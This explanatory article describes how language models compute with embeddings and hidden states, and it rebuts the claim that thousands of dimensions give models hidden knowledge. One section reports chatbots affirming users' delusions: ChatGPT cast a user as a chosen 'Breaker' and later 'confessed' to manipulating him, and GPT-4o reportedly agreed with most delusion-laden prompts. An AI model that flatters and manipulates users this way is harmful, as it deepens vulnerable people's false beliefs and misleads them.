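# Embedding dimensions and the claim that they give language models hidden knowledge

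## How a language model turns text into vectors

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce their answers by repeating this computation, one piece at a time. Because the program can only do arithmetic, it first converts each piece of text into a vector, which is a list of numbers of a fixed length. Engineers often call these vectors embeddings, and they call the length of the list its number of dimensions. Current models use thousands of dimensions.

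Some people argue that because humans can picture at most three dimensions and a language model computes in thousands, the model has hidden knowledge that humans cannot reach. Researchers also use the term "hidden knowledge" for something largely unrelated that they can measure. A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though a score computed from its internal numbers is higher for the correct one. To judge either idea, a reader needs to know what the vectors are and how a model computes with them.

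### From a sentence to the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers settle the full list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before they train the model. A common method, byte pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text, until the list is as long as the developers want. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), those two openly downloadable models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, including some that only mark the layout of a chat.

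A toy model with four tokens is enough to show the steps. Each token has a number and a row of three coordinates, which are the numbers that make up a vector.

| Number | Token | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | cat | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | sat | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | down | 1 | −1 | 1 |

This is the embedding table. It has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary and one column for each of the d coordinates, where d is the width of the model. It therefore holds V × d numbers, which here is 4 × 3 = 12. The values in this toy example are arbitrary. In a real model they start out random, and training adjusts them.

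When the model receives the text "the cat", the program looks up rows 1 and 2, and the position of "cat" starts with the vector (0, 2, −1).

The vectors then pass through the model's layers. Each layer computes a result from the vectors at all positions. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) points out that the layer adds this result to its input rather than replacing the input, which is why specialists also call the running total at each position the "residual stream". The more usual name is "hidden state", meaning the vector that the model holds for one token position after a given layer.

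Most layers have two parts. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the attention part as drawing on the vectors at the current position and at all earlier ones. Only the attention part lets one token's vector affect another's. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Suppose that, at the position of "cat", the attention part adds (1, 0, 0.5), which is half of the vector for "the". The hidden state becomes (1, 2, −0.5). If the feed-forward part then adds (−1.5, −1, 1.5), the hidden state becomes (−0.5, 1, 1).

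A real model computes both additions with large matrices of trained numbers, and it has many layers (96 in GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020). The toy model also leaves out word order and some rescaling that keeps the numbers in a workable range. GPT-2 and GPT-3 add a vector for each token's position before the first layer, while many newer models handle position inside the attention part.

After the last layer, the model uses an unembedding matrix to get from three coordinates back to a choice among four tokens. This matrix has one column of d numbers for each token. The model multiplies the last hidden state by a token's column, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get the token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next position (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). Some models, including the toy model, reuse the embedding table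 as the unembedding matrix.

| Token | Products added up | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (−0.5 × 2) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 1) | 0 | 3% |
| cat | (−0.5 × 0) + (1 × 2) + (1 × −1) | 1 | 7% |
| sat | (−0.5 × −1) + (1 × 1) + (1 × 2) | 3.5 | 88% |
| down | (−0.5 × 1) + (1 × −1) + (1 × 1) | −0.5 | 2% |

A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities add up to one. The program then picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. If it picks "sat", it appends it to the text and runs the computation again on "the cat sat". Any information in a hidden state reaches the user only through the tokens picked this way.

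### Three things that people call embeddings

Each row of the table is a token embedding. "Bank" has the same row whether the sentence is about rivers or loans. Google's *Embeddings*, a unit of its online machine learning course, calls such vectors static and lists as a limitation that a single point has to represent all the meanings of a word. Older systems such as word2vec, the unit's example, had only such a table.

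Hidden states are also called embeddings, and they depend on the surrounding text. If the toy text had been "sat cat" instead of "the cat", the attention part would have added (−0.5, 0.5, 1), which is half of the row for "sat", and moved "cat" to (−0.5, 2.5, 0) instead of (1, 2, −0.5). The token embedding of "cat" is the same in both cases, but the hidden state already differs after half a layer. In a large model with dozens of layers, the hidden state over "bank" can contain a good deal of information about which kind of bank the sentence is about.

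In search, "embedding" has another meaning: one vector for a whole sentence or document. Developers commonly get this vector by averaging a model's hidden states or by taking the hidden state at a chosen position. The search program computes a vector for the query, compares it with the stored document vectors and returns the documents with the nearest ones, on the assumption that texts with nearby vectors have similar content. These vectors need not have the same number of dimensions as any chatbot's hidden states. When an article gives the number of dimensions in "the embedding", it is worth checking which kind of vector the number describes.

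Token embeddings also last longer than hidden states. The embedding table and the matrices inside the layers consist of parameters, which are numbers that training sets and that then stay the same from one text to the next. The model computes hidden states anew for each text from the parameters and the text itself. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly lists weights (another word for parameters) and states in separate tables.

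*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, without letting it look anything up. GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly when it received only an instruction and the question, 68.0% when the prompt also contained one solved example, and 71.2% when it contained more examples. The model's parameters were the same in all three conditions, but the added examples changed its hidden states.

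GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, but for one token it computes only about 1.2 million hidden-state coordinates (96 hidden states of 12,288 coordinates each).

### The size of the table and the width of the vectors

Embedding a token reduces its number of coordinates, though the word "embedding" suggests to many people that the model lifts a word into a bigger space. A token's number is only a label (token 4 is not twice token 2), so the standard way to write the token as a vector is to give it one coordinate for every entry in the vocabulary and set all of them to zero except its own. In the toy example, "cat" is (0, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying that vector by the embedding table picks out row 2, so the lookup goes from V coordinates to d. That is from four to three in the toy example, and from 201,088 to 2,880 in OpenAI's open models, a reduction by a factor of about 70. Google likewise defines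 embeddings as low-dimensional representations of high-dimensional data.

The long vector is almost entirely zeros and records only which of the V tokens is present. The short vector can also identify the token, provided that no two rows are the same, and still have room for what the layers will add. The lookup adds no information about the particular text, because the same token always gets the same row.

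GPT-3 is old by now, but its dimensions are public and its arithmetic is easy to follow. The paper gives a width of 12,288 and takes over the tokenization of its predecessor, GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens according to the walk-through in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The embedding table therefore holds

50,257 × 12,288 = 617,558,016

numbers, or about 618 million. That is 0.35% of the 175 billion parameters. Nearly all the rest sit in the layers, which is also where most of the research on stored facts has looked. In a small model the proportions are quite different: the smallest version of GPT-3 has 125 million parameters and a width of 768, and there the same calculation gives a table of 38.6 million numbers, close to a third of the model.

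Newer open models have larger vocabularies and mostly narrower vectors. OpenAI's model card gives the figures below for gpt-oss. The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) gives those for GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), which collects the official configurations of many models, gives those for Qwen3.5 4B, a small model from Alibaba. The size of each embedding table is V × d.

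| Model | Vocabulary (V) | Width (d) | Embedding table | All parameters | Table's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 50,257 | 12,288 | 618 million | 175 billion | 0.35% |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 201,088 | 2,880 | 579 million | 20.9 billion | 2.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 201,088 | 2,880 | 579 million | 116.8 billion | 0.5% |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 154,880 | 6,144 | 952 million | 744 billion | 0.13% |
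| Qwen3.5 4B (2026) | 248,320 | 2,560 | 636 million | 4 billion | 15.9% |

The GLM-5 report leaves the embedding table and the output matrix out of its total, so the share in that row is approximate. The oldest model in the table is twice as wide as the next widest. Qwen3.5 4B has about a fortieth of GPT-3's parameters but a larger embedding table, because its vocabulary is much larger.

Developers choose the size of the vocabulary largely for efficiency. In *Solar Open Technical Report*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain that a larger vocabulary generally encodes the same text in fewer tokens but makes the embedding table bigger, an overhead they call negligible for models with more than 100 billion parameters. Vocabulary size hardly changes within a family of models. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists nine OPT models, ranging from 125 million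 to 175 billion parameters, all with a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens.

Width is also a design choice, which developers must make before the model processes any text, because d sets the shape of the embedding table and of the matrices in every layer, and training can only change the values inside those shapes. The GPT-3 team trained eight models with widths from 768 to 12,288. They say they chose the exact architectural numbers for computational efficiency and to spread the work evenly across their processors, so the width of 12,288 partly reflects how OpenAI laid out its hardware in 2020. They also cite earlier research suggesting that a model's prediction error is not very sensitive to such choices within a fairly broad range.

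In some recent designs, the running total is wider than d. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a model series from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a scheme that carries several parallel vectors of length d from layer to layer at each token position, which makes the total a few times wider. Each layer still receives a single vector of length d, which is a mixture of the parallel ones.

The two gpt-oss models have the same vocabulary and the same number of embedding dimensions (2,880), but the larger model has more than five times as many parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the larger model scored 80.1% and the smaller one 71.5%, both without tools and at their highest reasoning setting. The number of dimensions cannot explain this gap, because it is the same in both models. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weaker performance on knowledge-related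 tasks to its smaller size.

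## The claim that many dimensions give access to hidden knowledge

Only some of the people who credit a chatbot with hidden knowledge mention dimensions. Some of them mean the length of the model's vectors, and others mean another realm of existence. Only vector length is a property of language models, so it helps to sort the public examples by meaning before judging the argument.

### What people have claimed

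When a language model produces a fluent but false statement, engineers call it a hallucination. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI until he resigned in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024), objected to the term. "LLMs don't hallucinate," he wrote on Twitter. "They're just windows into alternate realities in the latent space." Latent space is the range of all values that a model's internal vectors could take, so the remark is about vectors. But Mostaque did not mention there how many dimensions the vectors have, or claim that the alternate realities are true.

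Some of the replies collected in Futurism's *LLMs don't hallucinate* went further. One enthusiast wrote of "the Akashic Records in silicon", a reference to the New Age belief in an archive of all events and thoughts that exists outside the physical world. Another user answered that language models perceive training data, not reality, which Futurism thought was the fairest response. Mostaque was right in one sense, because the same computation produces true and false sentences, and the vectors behind both lie in the same space. But if a chatbot writes a false biography of someone, the events it made up did not happen anywhere.

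In 2025 New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill heard from people who believed that ChatGPT had revealed a hidden truth to them. Hill said that ChatGPT had repeatedly suggested her as a contact, according to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*. The best-known case is that of Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* recounts that he asked about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation, and ChatGPT described him as one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others. These messages about a fake world and a chosen few have nothing to do with vectors. Neither do the claims of a man whose former wife spoke to Rolling Stone writer Miles Klee. After months of talking to a chatbot, he told her that he had access to secrets she would not believe, as Klee recalled in KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual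 Delusions*.

Dimensions do come up in the story of "The Architect", which Jules Evans (2025) tells in *Sir Robert Edward Grant and The Architect*, based on an interview with Grant. Grant is an author on sacred mathematics with a large New Age following. In May 2025, during a tour of the Egyptian pyramids, he uploaded ten years of his mathematical work to ChatGPT, which he had named The Architect. It then generated claims that it knew past lives and future destinies because it was "tuned to the fifth dimensional recursion mirror", and that Grant had programmed a "fifth-dimensional harmonic field" 13,000 years earlier, in Atlantis. Grant later gave his followers a code that let them talk to it. In a video that KQED played on air, a chatbot asked about the Akashic Records uses the word in much the same way when it describes a cosmic war over the "higher dimensional aspect" of the Earth.

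Few of the public examples base their argument on the vectors. A forum user called interdimensionalmeme comes closest, describing latent space as a "multi-dimensional conceptual map that humans don't have direct access to" but the model does. cloudstreet-dev's *Latent Space as Idea Space*, a chapter of an online book, says the space has "roughly 100,000 dimensions" and that a rough map of it would let readers steer a model toward thoughts that neither they nor the model would reach by default. The figure is odd because GPT-3, the widest model in the previous section, has 12,288 dimensions, and 100,000 looks more like the size of a vocabulary.

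*What if ChatGPT is Actually a Tour Guide From Another World?* begins with a sound explanation of embeddings as coordinates. It reduces a 3,072-dimensional space to three dimensions and builds the result as a walled garden in Minecraft. The figure may not describe ChatGPT's hidden states, since OpenAI sells a text-embedding model for search whose vectors have 3,072 coordinates. The article then describes ChatGPT as an "emissary" that moves through the thousands of dimensions the garden leaves out. This is harmless enough as a teaching device, but it could easily lead a reader to think of the vectors as a place with things to discover.

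It is unclear how many people believe any of this. Good Internet's *One flew over Latent Space*, a sceptical newsletter essay about chatbot delusions, calls the evidence largely anecdotal and says some of the stranger posts may be jokes.

### Where the revelations come from

If chatbots drew on something beyond human writing, one would expect at least some of their material to be unfamiliar. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) traces the images and phrases in two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, to earlier texts. Shanahan held both conversations, one mostly about consciousness (43,000 words) and the other about spiritual themes and the end of the world (14,000 words). Singler, who worked with him on tracing the sources, has done fieldwork among New Age believers and transhumanists.

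The more exotic terms came from earlier sources. "Mindfire", the name under which Claude played a godlike intelligence, was in Shanahan's opening prompt, and people usually credit the idea to a 1998 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The "noosphere", a collective mind of the planet, comes from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Claude also produced a chant from a Buddhist sutra and another from Aleister Crowley's *Gnostic Mass*, both with mistakes. Shanahan and Singler conclude that much of the text is either direct quotation or a remix of elements that may have circulated for decades. The Akashic Records also appear in the transcripts, and the enthusiast who replied to Mostaque mentioned both them and the noosphere, so people and models seem to be drawing on the same writing.

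This is good evidence about the vocabulary, though it comes from two conversations with one model in March 2024, and Shanahan was openly coaxing it. Anthropic does not publish its training data, so the sources are likely but unconfirmed. Shanahan and Singler suggest searching the internet for the model's exact sentences. Where the search finds nothing, they are fairly confident that the model has done more than repeat its training data. Their study is about words and culture and does not discuss the number of embedding dimensions, so the case against inferring hidden knowledge from that number has to rest on how embeddings work in general.

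A chatbot's agreement is very weak evidence for a user's belief, though users often take it as confirmation. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin, interviewed in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, says chatbots often mirror and build on a user's beliefs with hardly any disagreement. Tom's Hardware reported a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o responded affirmatively to 68% of prompts suggesting psychosis or other dangerous delusions. When Torres eventually grew suspicious and challenged ChatGPT, it replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." This confession is no better as evidence than the earlier revelation, because both followed where he had taken the conversation.

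### "Dimension" as a count and as a realm

In mathematics, the number of dimensions of a space is how many numbers it takes to specify a position in it. Physical space needs three. A recipe that gives quantities for twelve ingredients is a point in a twelve-dimensional space, though following it requires only ordinary physical space. Richard Coyne (2023) printed out a model's vector for the word "architecture", which is a list of 2,048 decimals such as 0.0742 and −0.0668. A hidden state in GPT-3 is a longer list of the same kind, and at two bytes per number it takes up about 25 kilobytes of ordinary computer memory.

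In Grant's exchanges with The Architect, the fifth dimension is a realm in which someone can leave a message in one lifetime and recover it in another. The fifth dimension of a model's hidden state is a single number, coordinate 5. Its place in the order is arbitrary, since a programmer could swap coordinate 5 with coordinate 900 throughout the model's parameters without changing any output.

The popular argument confuses these two meanings. A model does compute in thousands of dimensions, but the argument concludes from this that it can reach places that humans, with only three dimensions, cannot. Replacing "dimensions" with "numbers in a list" shows the mistake. It is still true that a model represents each token by a list of thousands of numbers, but this doesn't suggest that the model has access to hidden places.

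The terms "latent" and "hidden" are similarly misleading. AI and Faith's *What is latent space?* explains that "latent" literally means hidden, and that machine learning uses it for the space into which a model maps the data it observes. Hidden states are called hidden because they occur between the input and the output, where a chatbot user does not see them, but anyone who runs an openly downloadable model can print out every one.

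### The argument in four premises

Someone who keeps strictly to the mathematical meaning can still make a case worth answering. It has four premises:

1. A language model works with vectors of thousands of dimensions.
2. So large a space contains relations that humans cannot see.
3. Some of these relations amount to knowledge that goes beyond the training texts.
4. The model can consult this knowledge and report it.

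The width is real. AI Prospects' *LLMs and Beyond*, a serious essay on latent space, gives 4,096 dimensions for Meta's Llama models.

The premise about unseen relations is partly true, because nobody has a full list of what the vectors encode. Coyne says a person would struggle to label the 2,048 axes in his example. AI Prospects adds that thousands of dimensions can hold a vast number of distinguishable concepts, but this claim about capacity needs a separate calculation.

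But "cannot see" can mean either "cannot picture" or "cannot find out". In the toy model of the previous section, "cat" was (0, 2, −1) and "sat" was (−1, 1, 2). Their coordinates differ by 1, 1 and 3, so the distance between them is the square root of 1 + 1 + 9, or about 3.3. With 4,096 coordinates, the same formula has 4,096 terms, which a laptop adds up in far less than a second. Anyone with the vectors can therefore measure distances in a space that no human can picture. The only reason outsiders cannot do this for ChatGPT is that OpenAI does not release its hidden states.

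The strongest argument that language models hold knowledge beyond their training texts is based on compression. In *Latent Space as a New Medium*, Kevin Kelly describes how a model uses the many relationships that things share to store information about all of them at once, so that an image model can store the information it needs about faces without storing any particular face. A language model's vectors could therefore contain a pattern that runs through thousands of documents but that no single author ever wrote down. Such a pattern would still come from the documents. How far models can go beyond their texts depends on training and reasoning, and can't be determined from the number of dimensions in their vectors.

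The last premise combines two abilities, using hidden states and describing them correctly, but a model can have the first without the second. A model uses its hidden states whenever it computes a next token, so it has access to them in a limited sense. But the internet is full of writing about latent space and higher dimensions, and a model trained on that writing can produce more of it whether or not the result matches anything in its vectors, which is enough to explain the Architect's account of its own powers.

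The remaining step is the inference from width to relations, and every later step depends on it. This inference relies on the size of a space as evidence of what the space contains.

### An untrained model, a photograph and a single number

Before training, GPT-3 already had its full width and all its parameters, but the parameters were random. Each token's vector, such as the one for "cat", had a nearest neighbour, but which one was a matter of chance. Asked a trivia question, a model in this state gives every token in the vocabulary, including the correct one, roughly the same probability, about 1 in 50,000. After training, with the same number of dimensions, GPT-3 answered roughly two thirds of the TriviaQA questions correctly.

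One could reply that the claim was always about width and training together, since nobody credits untrained models with knowledge. This is reasonable, but it means giving up the inference from width alone to hidden knowledge and asking instead what training supplies.

Trained models can contain a small-scale version of the same case. Treasure (2025), in *From chatbots to astral intelligences*, a study of spiritual beliefs about AI, describes "glitch tokens", which set off strange or evasive output when a user asks a model to repeat them. One of these, "Leilan", surfaced in 2023, apparently in connection with a character in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. A group called the Order of the Vermillion Star has since formed around a goddess of that name who emerged from GPT-3, though Treasure finds it hard to tell how much of the devotion is fiction. The usual explanation of glitch tokens is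 that they were in the vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in the training text, so their rows in the embedding table stayed close to their random starting values. The vector for "Leilan" had as many dimensions as the vector for any other token in the model. If the usual explanation applies, the token behaved strangely because the model had learned almost nothing about it.

A photograph is another example of something that has many dimensions but no hidden knowledge. A 10-megapixel colour picture has 10 million pixels, each with three values, for red, green and blue. The picture is therefore a list of 30 million numbers, or a point in a space of 30 million dimensions, which is about 2,400 times the width of GPT-3. It may show something the photographer missed, such as a face in a window, but that detail is there because light from the window entered the lens.

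The space of possible photographs also shows why size proves so little. If each value can take 256 levels, there are 256 to the power of 30 million possible pictures, a number with about 72 million digits. They include a legible photograph of a page from every lost play by Sophocles, but also a photograph of every possible forgery of that page, in the same handwriting and the same light. Nothing about the space marks out the genuine page, so finding it would require already knowing what Sophocles wrote. Latent space likewise has positions for both true and false statements, and more dimensions make room for more of both.

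Unlike a photograph, a model performs computations. A defender of the claim who raises this as an objection concedes that the explanation lies in the computation and in what the model learned in training.

A single dimension can hold a whole library if its value can have enough digits. Computers store each character of plain English text as a number from 0 to 255, and "c", "a" and "t" are 99, 97 and 116. Written with three digits each and placed after a decimal point, they make the single number 0.099097116. A library of 10,000 books with 500,000 characters each fits into one number in the same way, with 15 billion digits after the point. A library may seem too passive to count as knowledge, but the method also works for GPT-3. If each parameter is stored at 16 bits, it has one of 65,536 possible values, which can be written with five digits. The whole model then becomes a single number of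 875 billion digits. A program could unpack that number and run the model, so one dimension can hold everything GPT-3 learned in training.

So the number of dimensions is neither sufficient nor necessary for knowledge, though it does matter to engineers. Each coordinate in a working model has a limited number of digits, so a vector with more coordinates can hold more information about the text at hand. Spreading information over many coordinates also lets a model compare and combine it by simple multiplication and addition, which would not work if a whole library were encoded in the digits of one number.

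## What a single dimension represents

A single coordinate of a hidden state, such as coordinate 5, usually represents nothing that anyone can name. A programmer could swap two coordinates throughout a model, or even replace every coordinate with a mixture of all the old ones, without changing the model's output. A width of 4,096 therefore doesn't mean that the model has 4,096 separate meanings, one for each coordinate. Most properties that researchers find in hidden states lie along directions, which are weighted combinations of many coordinates.

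### Word vectors from a table of counts

The reason is easiest to see in word2vec, the older system that is little more than an embedding table. Word2vec trains two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for the word as context, meaning as a neighbour of other words. The dot product of two vectors is the same sum of products that gave the logits in the toy model. Training raises the dot product of a word vector and a context vector when the two words occur together in the text, and lowers it for pairs drawn at random.

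Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which values these dot products approach:

word · context = log(observed count ÷ count expected by chance) − log k

Here k is the number of random pairs that the program draws for each real one. Suppose a text contains a million word-context pairs, with "tea" as the word in 1,000 of them and "cup" as the context in 500. By chance, the two would appear together in 1,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5 pairs. If they appear together in 50, that is 100 times as often as chance, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. With k = 5, training pushes the dot product towards 4.6 − ln 5, or about 3.

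The two lists of vectors are therefore a compressed version of a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. Mathematicians call this factorisation because multiplying the two smaller tables gives back the large one. Levy and Goldberg used 189,533 words from English Wikipedia as both the words and the contexts, so their full table had about 36 billion cells. At 500 coordinates per vector, the two lists contain only 190 million numbers.

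Short vectors cannot reproduce every cell, so the formula is exact only when the vectors are long enough. With k = 1, word2vec missed the best possible value of its training objective by 31.4% with 100 dimensions and by 7.4% with 1,000. The extra dimensions helped it fit counts from Wikipedia more closely.

### Turning the axes

The counts determine what the dot products should be, but they leave the coordinates open. If someone doubles coordinate 1 in every word vector and halves it in every context vector, all the dot products stay the same. The general rule is short. Call the table of word vectors W and the table of context vectors C, and let A be any matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Then

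(WA)(A⁻¹Cᵀ) = WCᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns trade places. The new vectors make exactly the same predictions as the old ones, so nothing in the text favours one set of axes over another.

Rotations are a special case because they also preserve the lengths of the word vectors and the angles between them. In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation changes (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

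| Word | Before | After | Length before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) | 3.16 |
| coffee | (2, 2) | (0, 2.83) | 2.83 |

The rotation has changed all four coordinates, but the dot product of the two words is still 8 (3 × 2 + 1 × 2 before, 1.41 × 0 + 2.83 × 2.83 after), and the angle between them is still 26.6 degrees. Someone who took coordinate 1 to mean "served hot" would now have to conclude that coffee isn't hot at all. The vectors encode information about tea and coffee through their relationships to each other and to the context vectors, which the rotation preserves.

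### Rotating a whole transformer

A modern language model does much more than take dot products of word vectors, but its layers also read hidden states by multiplying and adding. In the toy model, the last hidden state was (−0.5, 1, 1) and the unembedding column for "sat" was (−1, 1, 2), which gave a logit of 3.5. Rotating the first two coordinates of both vectors by 45 degrees gives (−1.06, 0.35, 1) and (−1.41, 0, 2). The products of matching coordinates change from 0.5, 1 and 2 to 1.5, 0 and 2, but the logit is still 3.5.

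*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved that a rotation can change every hidden state in a transformer without changing any of its logits. The method rotates the embedding table and every matrix that writes to the hidden state, and builds the opposite rotation into every matrix that reads from it, including the unembedding matrix.

The toy model left out the rescaling steps, which need some preparation before the rotation. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a hidden state by its length (up to a constant). A rotation doesn't change the length, so the program can rotate before or after dividing and get the same result. But the model then multiplies each coordinate by its own trained scale, and this step depends on the axes. Doubling coordinate 1 turns coffee's (2, 2) into (4, 2), but it doesn't change the rotated version, (0, 2.83), because its coordinate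 1 is zero.

Merging the scales into the next matrix solves this, since scaling and then multiplying by a matrix is the same as multiplying by one adjusted matrix. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each one. Ashkboos and colleagues move that subtraction back into the embedding table and the matrices that write to the hidden state. Both changes only regroup the arithmetic, so they also leave the output unchanged.

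SliceGPT is a method for making models smaller. It runs sample text through a model, finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, and rotates the model so that these become the first coordinates. The last coordinates then matter little and can be deleted. With a quarter of the coordinates deleted and no retraining, OPT 66B kept 99% of its average score on five question-answering and common-sense tests, and Llama 2 70B kept 96%. The deletion did make Llama 2 70B worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.32 to 4.60. Deleting the rows or columns with the smallest values without rotating first raised perplexity into the thousands after just a few deletions.

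*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) used the same theorem to store a model's numbers in 4 bits each, which allows only 16 different values. Its rotation makes each new coordinate an equally weighted sum of old ones, with plus and minus signs chosen partly at random. If coordinate 5 had represented something, the rotation would spread it thinly over a great many coordinates. The rotation alone does not change the output, but rounding to 4 bits does. After rounding, Llama 2 70B's perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on the same kind of tests. Later methods choose the rotation more carefully. SpinQuant, one of several that *DFRot* (2024) describes, trains it, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) looks for rotations that make the matrices easier to compress.

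A model's axes seem to depend largely on chance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that separately trained transformers compute the same function, but in hidden states that differ by what is essentially a random rotation. One matrix multiplication is reported to translate between them. If this is right, coordinate 5 in one model does not correspond to coordinate 5 in another. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and the largest model it tests is Pythia-70m, which is tiny by current standards.

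The freedom to rotate applies to hidden states but not to every part of a transformer. In the feed-forward part, the model computes another list of numbers and applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, so rotating the list would change the result unless the program undid the rotation before applying the function. Single numbers in that list are more likely to have a meaning of their own, but they are not the "thousands of dimensions" of an embedding.

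### Deleting half the coordinates

If information is spread over many coordinates, a vector should still be useful after losing quite a few of them. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, using six text embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text. They deleted a random half of the coordinates, repeated this ten times, and measured performance on 14 retrieval (search) and 12 classification datasets, all in English. The table gives the share of the original score that remained.

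| Model | Coordinates before deletion | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet (base) | 768 | 97.7% | 96.6% |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3% | 95.4% |
| E5 (large) | 1,024 | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Sentence-T5 (base) | 768 | 95.9% | 97.8% |

The retrieval figure for E5-Mistral comes from a smaller version of the benchmark. According to the abstract, the losses are less than 10%, which is true of every entry except Contriever's retrieval score. The losses are small because comparing two vectors means adding up one term per coordinate. A random half of the terms gives roughly half the total for every document, so the order of the search results hardly changes.

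Takeshita and colleagues also deleted coordinates one at a time. For 430 of the 1,024 coordinates in E5 (large), deletion raised the average classification score. The individual effects were tiny, and the score stayed between about 0.7140 and 0.7146 whichever coordinate was missing. The researchers suggest that random deletion lowers scores so little because it removes harmful coordinates along with helpful ones, though they do not know why some coordinates are harmful. No coordinate in any of the six models was harmful on all 13 retrieval datasets.

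How many coordinates an embedding can lose before it performs worse depends on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found classification the most robust, while retrieval and similarity judgements got steadily worse as the vectors got shorter. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), gte-Qwen2 classified texts almost as well with 256 coordinates as with all of them, but its retrieval was already worse at 1,024. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) reports that five models kept 94% to 98% of their retrieval quality at 512 coordinates. At 64, one kept 80.4% and another 62.5%. It makes sense that classification holds up better, since sorting texts into a few classes takes less information than finding the right document among thousands.

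The loss can be much worse for chatbots. Takeshita and colleagues removed half the dimensions of the last hidden state in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the unembedding step. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama fell from 68.1% to about 58% and Qwen from 71.8% to 70.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both fell from about 76% to below 5%. A maths solution runs to many tokens, and one wrong token can make everything after it wrong, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only one choice among a few options.

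Shortening probably hurt the models more than their almost unchanged scores on SQuAD v2, a reading test, would indicate. Both shortened models scored exactly 50.07%, whichever half was missing. About half of the test's questions have no answer in the text, so a model can get this score by never answering.

Some developers use Matryoshka training to make embeddings that can be shortened. The first 64 coordinates have to work as an embedding by themselves, and so do the first 128, the first 256 and so on. This may be unnecessary for moderate cuts, because *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) finds that ordinary embeddings withstand shortening about as well unless the cut is heavy. But Matryoshka training does give the order of the coordinates a meaning. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found that in three such models, the first coordinates placed texts near others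 on the same topic better than the last ones did, and better than the first ones did after shuffling. That meaning belongs to blocks rather than single coordinates, because rotating the first 64 among themselves would leave every dot product at these lengths unchanged.

### Coordinates with very large values

In many transformers, a few coordinates have far larger values than the rest, in the same positions across texts. *BERT Busters* (2021) studied them in several related models, including BERT, a 2018 Google model that encodes text rather than writing it. Disabling a handful of these outlier coordinates changed less than 0.0001% of BERT's parameters but seriously damaged its performance. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) disabled an outlier in the base version of BERT by setting 24 of its roughly 110 million parameters to zero. It traces the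 outliers to how often tokens occur in the training text. This is about as close as a single coordinate comes to representing something that can be named, and word frequency is not secret knowledge.

Outliers may also have a mechanical function. Because normalisation divides a vector by its length, one huge coordinate makes all the others smaller. For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Adding a third coordinate of 12 increases the length to 13, so the first two become 0.23 and 0.31. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that models use outliers to rescale in this way. In its experiments, models trained with much smaller values when the architecture was changed to do the rescaling by other means.

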